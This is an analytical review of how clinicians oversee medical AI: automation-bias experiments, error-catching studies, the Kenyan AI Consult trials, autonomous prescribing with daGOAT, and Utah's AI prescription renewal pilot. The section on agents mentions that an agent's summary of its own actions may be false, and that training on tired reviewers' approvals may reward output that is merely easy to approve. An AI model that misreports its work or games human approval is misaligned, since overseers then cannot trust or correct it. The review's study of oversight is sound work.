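Alert fatigue comes from too many false alarms. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites override rates of up to 95 percent for safety alerts. A perfect doctor would also override 95 alerts out of 100 if only five mattered, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a doctor who has dismissed dozens of useless alerts may dismiss an important one too. Adding warnings to counter automation bias can therefore make alert fatigue worse.

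### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

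| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the machine's suggestion was wrong. The exact figures probably don't carry over to practice. Radiologists who used a real product with a 30 percent error rate might soon stop trusting it, while a product that was nearly always right could make them less careful than they were in the experiment.

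A language model gives its advice in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive than a bare number. In Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to measure automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT (*Trust or Verify?*). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

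Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these scores cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

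Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether a doctor with a partly unreliable assistant does worse than a doctor alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that wrong advice reduces people's accuracy to well below their baseline. According to the review, correct advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but this must refer to the odds unless the baseline was below 10 percent. The harm from wrong advice supports the proposal to show clinicians the patient's data without a recommendation when the system lacks the relevant knowledge.

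*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a more extreme test, reported in a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases about critically ill neurological patients, along with AI advice. When the researchers had steered the advice toward a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent otherwise. Only two physicians noticed the manipulation. Advice designed to mislead is presumably more persuasive than an accidental error, so this result is closer to a worst case.

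Older software has similar effects. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts in an electronic prescribing system increased prescribing errors overall. In another, computers wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The miss rate may be lower here because doctors can easily look at the tracing, and people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

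### Errors that survive editing

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department, which found that when a doctor had changed an AI draft, it did not necessarily mean the doctor had checked it. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either a standard discharge document or one that a language model had drafted and a doctor had reviewed. They analyzed 117 documents, 58 of them from the AI group.

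Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, so 20 of these 44 errors remained. The numbers are small, so the true share of abbreviation errors that doctors catch could be from about 11 to 50 percent.

An invented statement probably stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the reader expects an expansion there and the wrong one often makes sense. In a prescription, "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and either one looks like a normal drug order. Software that leaves ambiguous abbreviations alone and asks the author what they mean would be a better safeguard than telling doctors to read more carefully.

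The researchers' reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final records. That is reassuring, but with 58 AI-assisted documents, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as 5 percent. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well.

Review can also make a draft worse, which the escalation formula did not account for. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarizes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand and then edited AI drafts. For completeness, the handwritten notes scored 4.03 out of 5, the edited drafts 4.23, and the unedited AI drafts 4.34. The loss from editing is small, and the doctors may have cut some details on purpose.

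*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revised specific details such as names and medication dosages. However, a study of edits can't show how many errors went uncorrected, and clinicians in Kenya left some harmful AI advice in patients' records.

### A pharmacist and a model together

Ong and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for having people and models work together. They compared pharmacists alone, a language model alone and the two together, using 40 complex cases they wrote based on real error reports from a Singapore hospital. The cases contained 91 prescribing errors. Six pharmacists each reviewed seven or eight cases alone and a different seven or eight with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had an hour and a half for each set. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem, proposed a suitable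 remedy and posed no significant risk to the patient.

| Errors correctly identified | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | About 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Wrong dosage | 52% | Not given | 43% |

The 44 percent figure follows from Ong and colleagues' statement that the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone on serious errors. The pair also did best overall, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Four of the six pharmacists had five years' experience or less, so a more senior group might have gained less.

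Even if the gain is real, the pair missed about a third of the serious errors, or roughly 10 of 29. In principle, the two should have done better. If the pharmacist and the model missed errors independently, at least one of them would catch this share of all errors:

1 − (0.54 × 0.49) = 74 percent

Together, the pharmacists and the model reached 61 percent. Either both tended to miss the same errors, or the pharmacists rejected some of the model's correct warnings. A hospital would want to know which, because a different model might catch the errors that both missed, while better evidence on the screen might persuade pharmacists to accept more of the correct warnings.

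The drop in accuracy on dosage errors is the most worrying result for a dosing system. Ong and colleagues note that dosing practice varies between regions and that the model's training data did not focus on current dosing guidelines. Accuracy would drop like this if pharmacists trusted wrong doses from the model, but with only six participants the drop could also be chance. A tool like this may be useful for finding interactions and contraindications, but the result is a reason to leave dose checks to conventional software with hard limits.

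The study also provides little evidence about vigilance, because the cases averaged more than two errors each and the pharmacists' task was to look for them. The same pharmacists would probably miss more errors on a ward where nearly every order is correct.

### Hard cases and little practice

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work, so people get less practice but must still handle the cases the machine can't. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarize the irony by saying that a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to intervene when it matters most.

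Escalation creates these conditions. In the earlier renewal example, people see 80 percent fewer requests, but the software is wrong on 7.5 percent of the ones they see, compared with 2 percent of all requests, so they need more skill and have fewer chances to develop it. Pilots and safety drivers who took over too late faced the same problem within seconds. A nurse who hadn't adjusted norepinephrine by hand for months would also face it if the drug's controller failed.

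The best-known evidence of skill loss in medicine is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centers in Poland had introduced AI that points out possible polyps during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

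A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was not a randomized trial. It compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. It also measured how well doctors find polyps without help, which is related to spotting a machine's mistakes, but doctors could lose one skill faster than the other.

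The evidence about trainees is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students may accept fluent answers instead of learning to work out a diagnosis, but it bases this partly on opinion pieces and surveys. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skills needed to oversee it. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though writing essays is very different from prescribing. The concern is reasonable even with little direct evidence, because clinicians learn to recognize an odd dose through practice.

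### Agents that work faster than their reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make all these problems worse. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission. After enough requests, the person approves them without much thought, which they call "approval fatigue".

The amount of material alone can make real review impossible. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to renew a prescription and handles 200 renewals a day. A pharmacist who spent 15 seconds on each of the 2,000 steps would need more than eight hours. If she approves only the final result, she has time to think about each patient, but she relies on the agent's account of what it did, which may be false. Her screen should therefore show the tool's log and the changes to the record instead of the agent's summary.

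Poor review can also make the next version of the system worse, because developers often train models on human approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, training may reward output that is easy to approve, leaving reviewers with even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk and report no experiment showing how often it happens.

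One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns information for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. They are right about the difference, but a pharmacist who reviews the same kind of renewal every day might still learn where an agent usually goes wrong, at least until an update changes its mistakes. Much of the evidence about agents comes from software development, so conclusions about agents in medicine are still mostly inferred from older automation.

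### Remedies and what they cost

The best-tested remedy for wrong language-model advice is a warning about the particular answer on the screen. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians with AI training. As in their earlier trial, the doctors worked through six cases and could consult a language model's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colored traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families.

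The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the loss in the earlier trial, though the two trials aren't directly comparable. The doctors got the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The inserted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other three models to detect. If all the models share a mistake, the light could be green for a wrong dose and make the doctor more confident in it.

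A traffic light takes only a moment to read, so it should add little time unless many lights are yellow or red. Explanations take longer to read and have worked less well. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing the reasons for an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own decision before they see the machine's. This should help because the clinician can't anchor on a dose she hasn't seen. A program can then compare the two doses and flag the case for review if they differ. If the clinician is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the model in 2 percent, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 percent. The benefit disappears when both doses are based on the same wrong patient weight.

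Mitchell and colleagues propose this design but report no results from clinicians, and it could be slow. At three minutes per order, 100 orders would take five hours, about as long as they would without AI. Users may also dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on the machine. A hospital could reserve the method for drugs with little room for error, where the extra minutes are easiest to justify, and skip it when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

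They also propose that the hospital plant known errors in the AI's output, check whether the reviewer catches them, and remove them before they can reach a patient. Planting one error in every 50 orders would take about 2 percent of the reviewer's time. It might also help her stay vigilant, because she would have something to find much more often than once in 700 orders.

A few planted errors can't measure one person's miss rate precisely. If a pharmacist misses 6 of 20, her true miss rate could be from about 12 to 54 percent. Estimating a rate near 30 percent to within 5 points takes around 320 planted errors, which is realistic for a department but would take a long time for one person. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, because pharmacists who catch every tenfold overdose may still miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation. Mitchell and colleagues caution that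 such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to judge staff instead of improving the system.

A forced second look can mean a confirmation screen or a second clinician. A screen takes only seconds, but if it appears on every order, it becomes one more alert for clinicians to dismiss. Two clinicians who each miss 30 percent of errors would together miss 9 percent if their misses were independent, but this requires a second full review. The second clinician shouldn't see that the first has approved the order, because that approval could influence her just as the machine's advice does.

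Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Practice without AI is the most direct response to skill loss, but it uses up some of the time the system was supposed to save. A hospital that can't spare that time shouldn't treat human review as a dependable fallback, or blame the reviewer who approved a wrong dose.

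## Trials and field studies with real patients

Experiments with written cases measure how often reviewers miss planted errors, but no patient is at risk. Studies in working clinics can show whether an AI's errors get into the treatment plan and whether anyone is harmed. Such studies are still rare for AI advice on treatment, and two of the most detailed come from the same chain of clinics in Kenya.

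### Harm added and harm removed

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024, Penda added an "AI Consult" button to its electronic records. When an officer pressed it, the software sent the notes written so far to GPT-4o, which replied with suggestions on diagnosis, tests and treatment. The officer could use or ignore them.

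In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that the advice followed local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, yet 115 replies (7.8 percent) contained an actively harmful recommendation. Presumably a long reply can follow the guidelines on most points and still include one bad suggestion. The most common fault was an unsuitable drug, which appeared in 54 replies, while 6 replies had an unsafe dose. The physicians also had safety concerns about the officers' own notes in 547 cases (37 percent), including 61 with a wrong or unsafe dose.

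The reviewers then compared the notes from before and after the advice, and counted changes in both directions:

| Change after the advice | Fully | Partly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the officer's notes removed | 67 | 51 | 118 |
| Harmful advice carried into the final record | 25 | 42 | 67 |

The balance is 51 records in the tool's favor. An accuracy figure can't show this, because it measures only what the model wrote. In another 362 cases, the tool gave helpful advice about a risk in the notes and the officer went ahead regardless. Most of the room for improvement was in what the officers did with the replies. If they had followed all the good advice and none of the bad, the same 1,469 replies would have led to 480 risks removed and no harmful advice adopted. If they had done the reverse, the result would have been 115 records with harmful advice and no risks removed.

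Officers adopted 58 percent of the harmful recommendations but, by Agweyu and colleagues' estimate, only 22 percent of the beneficial ones. This may be because following good advice usually means changing the plan, while an officer who changes nothing can be counted as having followed harmful advice. When the researchers audited the 37 replies that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. If the same is true of the less serious cases, many of the 67 harms were the officers' own mistakes, which the tool failed to correct.

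The count of 118 may also be too high. Officers pressed the button before finishing their notes, so some may have been about to write the safer plan anyway. The count also treats a mild risk the same as a fatal one. It depends on individual judgment too, since a second physician checked only a tenth of the cases, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

The officer was the only fallback when the tool was wrong, and officers kept 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations out of the record. Penda's clinical quality team checked later records and incident reports for the patients concerned and found no resulting injuries. This is reassuring, but with 67 cases of adopted advice, the true injury rate could still be over 4 percent. Patients who got worse and went to a different hospital also might not appear in Penda's records.

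### A randomized trial of a later version

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a second paper by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in the same 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The tool had the same name, but it had changed too much for the trial to confirm or refute the first version's error rate. Version 2.0 used a later release of GPT-4o and checked the notes automatically instead of waiting for the officer to press a button. It showed a green light for no problems, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones.

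The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who had seen the advice for one patient might apply it to the next. Interviewers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

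Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The direction probably changed because the two groups saw patients in different clinics. At Pipeline, for example, 585 patients saw officers without the tool and 90 saw officers with it, while at Kawangware the numbers were 24 and 329. A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a result:

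| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The tool cut failures by a quarter in each clinic, but looks worse overall because most of its patients were in the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one to use, but it ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so it is still compatible with no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious for advice that officers could ignore.

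The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the other. That difference of 32 is four times the difference in the number of failures between the groups, so the result could change if the missing patients did unusually badly or well.

The tool did improve the records. When physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan each had about 70 percent higher odds of a better rating if the officer had used the tool. But officers could copy the tool's text into their notes, so a better record doesn't necessarily mean the patient got better care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly. The tool cost about 4 US cents per consultation to run. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, but the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance.

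### Good warnings that officers ignored

A panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's replies that came with a red light. They rated 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so, 40 neutral, and 42 (4.2 percent) somewhat or clearly unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232 (23.2 percent).

The totals don't show whether the officers caught the unsafe replies. At least 190 of the 232 replies they rejected weren't considered unsafe by the panel, and the officers may have followed all 42 unsafe ones. Staff can therefore override advice often and still miss the unsafe advice, so a hospital that wants to know whether its staff catch errors has to count overrides of good and bad advice separately.

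The panel judged that officers' decisions to follow or reject the advice were clinically justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Officers rejected the advice completely in at most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484. Since only 42 replies were unsafe, in most of these cases the officer probably followed part of a sound recommendation and left out something important. Software could show officers which parts of a red alert are still unresolved before they close the record. For the few most dangerous problems, a hard limit would be safer than an alert that the officer can ignore.

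The 4.2 percent figure covers only red alerts, so it isn't comparable with the 7.8 percent for the first version. It also leaves out silent failures, such as a green light next to a wrong dose. Measuring those would require a separate review of consultations with green lights.

Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, six of which were deaths, to the tool. In the comparison between groups, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The confidence interval runs from a 70 percent reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. This is too uncertain to justify calling the tool "safe", as Agweyu and colleagues do in the paper's summary. They are more careful in the discussion, where they warn that the lack of a difference isn't evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

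### An algorithm that writes the prescription

A system can also issue the prescription itself and leave the clinician to object. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this with an algorithm called daGOAT in *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*. The patients had received blood-forming stem cells from a half-matched donor, usually a relative. After such a transplant, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's organs, which is called *graft-versus-host disease*. daGOAT prescribes ruxolitinib, which dampens this attack but can suppress blood cell production.

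daGOAT is a statistical model rather than a language model. *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* (2022) describes how it works:

risk score = fixed contribution from the transplant + contributions from the last 14 days of measurements

The fixed part covers what doctors know around the time of the transplant. The model then adds a contribution for each recent measurement and uses the total to forecast severe disease over the next 14 days. The same measurement can affect the forecast differently early and late in recovery, because the new immune system is still developing.

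The algorithm's prescriptions follow fixed rules. The registry entry for the trial *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* specifies 2.5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day for patients at moderate risk. They take it until at least day 60 after the transplant, and treatment ends after day 100. Patients at low risk get only the usual preventive drugs. If a patient's neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, fall below 0.1 × 10⁹ per liter, staff can halve the dose or stop the drug, and can resume it once blood counts recover.

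This last rule names a condition for restarting the drug as well as for stopping it, which addresses a problem that the insulin drip case exposed. A clinician still has to choose between half a dose and none. Continuing the drug could prolong the risk of infection, and stopping it could allow the immune attack to begin.

According to *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*, the system in the trial tracked more than 140 changing variables, and most physicians and patients agreed to let it prescribe, although they were free to change or refuse the prescription. This high acceptance is hard to interpret because the prescriptions may have been good, or the physicians may have deferred to a model that weighed more data than they could. Relying on a veto also means that a prescription goes ahead if a busy doctor does nothing, whereas an advisory system would issue none.

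A preventive algorithm's mistakes are also hard to identify. Suppose it selects 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop severe disease without the drug, and the drug prevents 20 of those cases. The other 70 patients didn't need the drug, but nobody can tell them apart from the 20 it protected. Reviewers therefore can't judge whether each veto was right or wrong, as they often can with a dose, and the effect can be measured only by comparing groups.

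The adult trial compared its participants with past patients. Under its protocol, *A prospective, single-arm clinical trial of prevention of severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, every participant received care guided by daGOAT, and researchers used *propensity score matching* to choose the controls. This method estimates, from recorded characteristics such as age and diagnosis, how likely each person was to be in the treated group, then compares people with similar estimates. It can't account for anything missing from the records, or for changes in hospital care since the earlier patients' transplants. The registry entry lists 115 participants, too few to measure rare side effects.

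Even a large improvement over past patients wouldn't prove that the algorithm selected the right patients, because ruxolitinib might have worked just as well if doctors had selected them or given it to everyone. Syfrah (2026), a site that tracks clinical trials, lists a planned phase 3 trial of 438 adults whom daGOAT classifies as intermediate to high risk. That trial could provide much better evidence about the drug in these patients. But if it enrolls no low-risk patients, it can't show whether withholding the drug from them is right. Comparing the algorithm's selections with physicians' would also require a group in which physicians decide who gets the drug.

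### Warnings about drug combinations

The largest of these studies concerns a much simpler task. Xiaodan Shao, Vivek Choudhary and Arnab Majumdar of Nanyang Business School in Singapore analyzed about 2.8 million prescriptions by some 1,700 doctors. *अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई* (Amar Ujala, 2026), a Hindi-language newspaper article, describes a system that compares each new drug with those the patient already takes and warns the doctor of dangerous combinations before the prescription is final. The article reports that doctors' errors fell by 8.6 percent.

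A second article in the newspaper, *डिजिटल साथी*, reports instead that doctors spotted and corrected 8.6 percent of potential errors involving drug combinations. These could be different quantities, because a doctor who learns to avoid a combination and never triggers the warning reduces errors without correcting one. On either account, more than nine in ten errors or potential errors remained. The figure doesn't measure injuries, and the benefit to patients also depends on how common the errors were. If 1 percent of the prescriptions had contained a dangerous combination, an 8.6 percent fall would mean about 2,400 fewer such prescriptions among 2.8 million.

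Both articles call the system AI, but ordinary software could do everything they describe, and has checked pairs of drugs against tables of known interactions for years. In its background section, the systematic review *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes such checks as ubiquitous in clinical decision support and their effect on patients as unproven. The Nanyang result is therefore better evidence for well-timed warnings than for AI, and it does not support using a language model to choose drugs.

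Doctors with heavy workloads benefited most, perhaps because they had been missing interactions they would have recognized when less busy. Over time, doctors also began to avoid risky combinations before any warning appeared. This shows that automation does not always erode skill, and it suggests that doctors can learn from a warning that appears while they are still deciding. But they could also learn from a wrong warning and stop prescribing a combination that some patients need.

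Neither article describes what happened when the system was wrong. A false warning could lead a doctor to drop a useful drug, and a missing one could make a dangerous combination look approved. If the researchers counted every change after a warning as a correction, some of the apparent benefit could come from harmful changes.

### Comparing the designs

The studies with a known comparison differ in how easily something other than the software could explain a benefit:

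| Study | Comparison | Other explanation for a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| First Kenyan tool | The same notes before and after the advice | The officer would have made the change anyway |
| Second Kenyan tool | Officers randomly assigned to work without it | Chance, or differences in missing patients |
| daGOAT in adults | Similar patients from the past | Other care improved, or the drug would help anyone |

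Random assignment guards against differences between groups that nobody recorded. Officers used the first Kenyan tool in 47 percent of consultations, perhaps for the harder cases, so comparing those consultations with the rest would confuse the tool's effect with the difficulty of the case. If the tool is assigned to officers at random, careful officers are about equally likely to be in either group, and a confidence interval can account for the remaining chance differences.

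The researchers assigned officers rather than individual patients, though, and patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Assuming a design effect of 1.5, as the researchers did, the 9,347 analyzed patients provided only about as much statistical information as 6,200 independent patients. The trial also included only one private network of city clinics with regular audits and training. Officers elsewhere might rely on the tool more heavily or be less able to act on its advice.

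Even the randomized trial was far too small to show whether the tool affected deaths. Six patients died in total, so each group would have had about three deaths if the tool made no difference. A tool that raised the risk of death by half would have added one or two, too few to distinguish from chance. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. The insulin pump trials had the same limitation, and a larger trial of each new version is unrealistic when the model may change every few months.

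The Kenyan trial also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilization. Its officers were already in the room and could take a few minutes to think, so we can infer little from its results about a nurse who has to take over a norepinephrine infusion.

A trial can be more informative about the fallback without being much larger. Researchers could run the tool for every patient but hide its advice from the control group. Reviewers would then look only at the cases where the advice was harmful, and count how often clinicians in each group did the harmful thing:

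harm caused by wrong advice = harmful decisions when clinicians saw it − harmful decisions when they didn't

Suppose each group has 100 such cases. If clinicians choose the harmful plan in 58 cases where they see the bad advice and in 20 where they don't, the advice caused about 38 of the 58. The earlier Kenyan study couldn't separate the harmful plans its tool caused from those clinicians would have chosen anyway, so it is unclear how much harm the tool added. Comparing the two groups this way would also work for good advice and for green lights. The trial would raise an ethical problem, because the software might detect a life-threatening mistake in the control group while its warning stays hidden. Researchers would have to decide in advance which warnings to reveal anyway, and the trial couldn't measure the effect of those.

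## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Software in Utah may eventually renew a prescription before any clinician has looked at the request, whereas in the Kenyan clinics an officer made the final decision for every patient. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state runs a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a state office agrees not to enforce particular rules against a company while it tests an AI product within set limits. Doctronic, which has a health chatbot and a telehealth service staffed by doctors, got the first such agreement for prescription renewals and opened its renewal service around the start of 2026.

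### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed the terms in October 2025, in a document still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The attached list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, from vitamins and allergy pills to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The agreement excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

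A patient proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs the prescription label or the pill bottle. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If Surescripts has a newer dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. It then renews the prescription or escalates the request. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

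A wrong renewal can still pass every check. Suppose a hospital doctor stops a man's lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, because his kidneys are failing. His old bottle has the right name on it, and the pharmacy record still shows an active prescription. If he doesn't mention the hospital stay, nothing alerts the AI to the problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges this weakness in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares pharmacy records with full health records. A full record may include the hospital's discharge summary and the kidney tests.

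The software can also turn away someone who needs the drug. If it can't read the photograph or match the name, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. It doesn't escalate the case, so a patient who has run out of pills still has none. Utah already has a better fallback. Without the prescriber's approval, pharmacists may give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that they have on file, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The software could at least tell the patient to ask for one.

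### Three phases of review

For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, an early news story that relied on a report in Politico, gave the first phase's threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients for the whole program. The list sorts its drugs into nine classes, so a separate count for each would mean 2,250 reviews before release. The agreement's threshold averages little more than one patient per drug, and the AI could leave the first phase without a doctor having checked a single renewal of some drugs on the list.

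The most recent account of the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, described it as still in the first phase after seven months. The article also said that doctors would check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to check every case. The terms may have changed, because the office's director can amend the plan in writing. Checking only 10 percent would remove the only period in which the AI acts alone and doctors still review every case.

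The agreement lasts 12 months from the final signature on October 24, 2025, and allows one extension of up to 12 more months. It is unclear whether the state has granted one.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. For the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They considered 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that gives:

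| AI's decision | Reviewer's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 65.5 |
| Renew | More information needed | 6.5 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19.3 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7 |

The reviewer therefore agreed with the AI on about 85 requests in 100. The 6.5 renewals that needed more information are the errors that matter most for safety, although many may have been harmless. The 8.7 needless escalations take up a doctor's time and make a patient wait, but a short delay does little harm for most drugs on the list.

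The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and doesn't give its size, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the AI had recommended 200 renewals, for example, the true agreement rate could be between about 86 and 94 percent.

A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and in most cases saw no need for more information. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor approved it, the appropriate share rises from 91 to 97 percent. This method can only raise the share, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. If a second doctor had objected to 5 percent of those, another four or five in every 100 recommended renewals would have been in dispute.

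Utah officials report in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is less reassuring than it would be if the reviewers had not relied on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out the man's hospital stay, both doctors would probably approve his lisinopril, and his case would count as agreement. The state could look for such errors by obtaining full health records for a random sample of approved patients.

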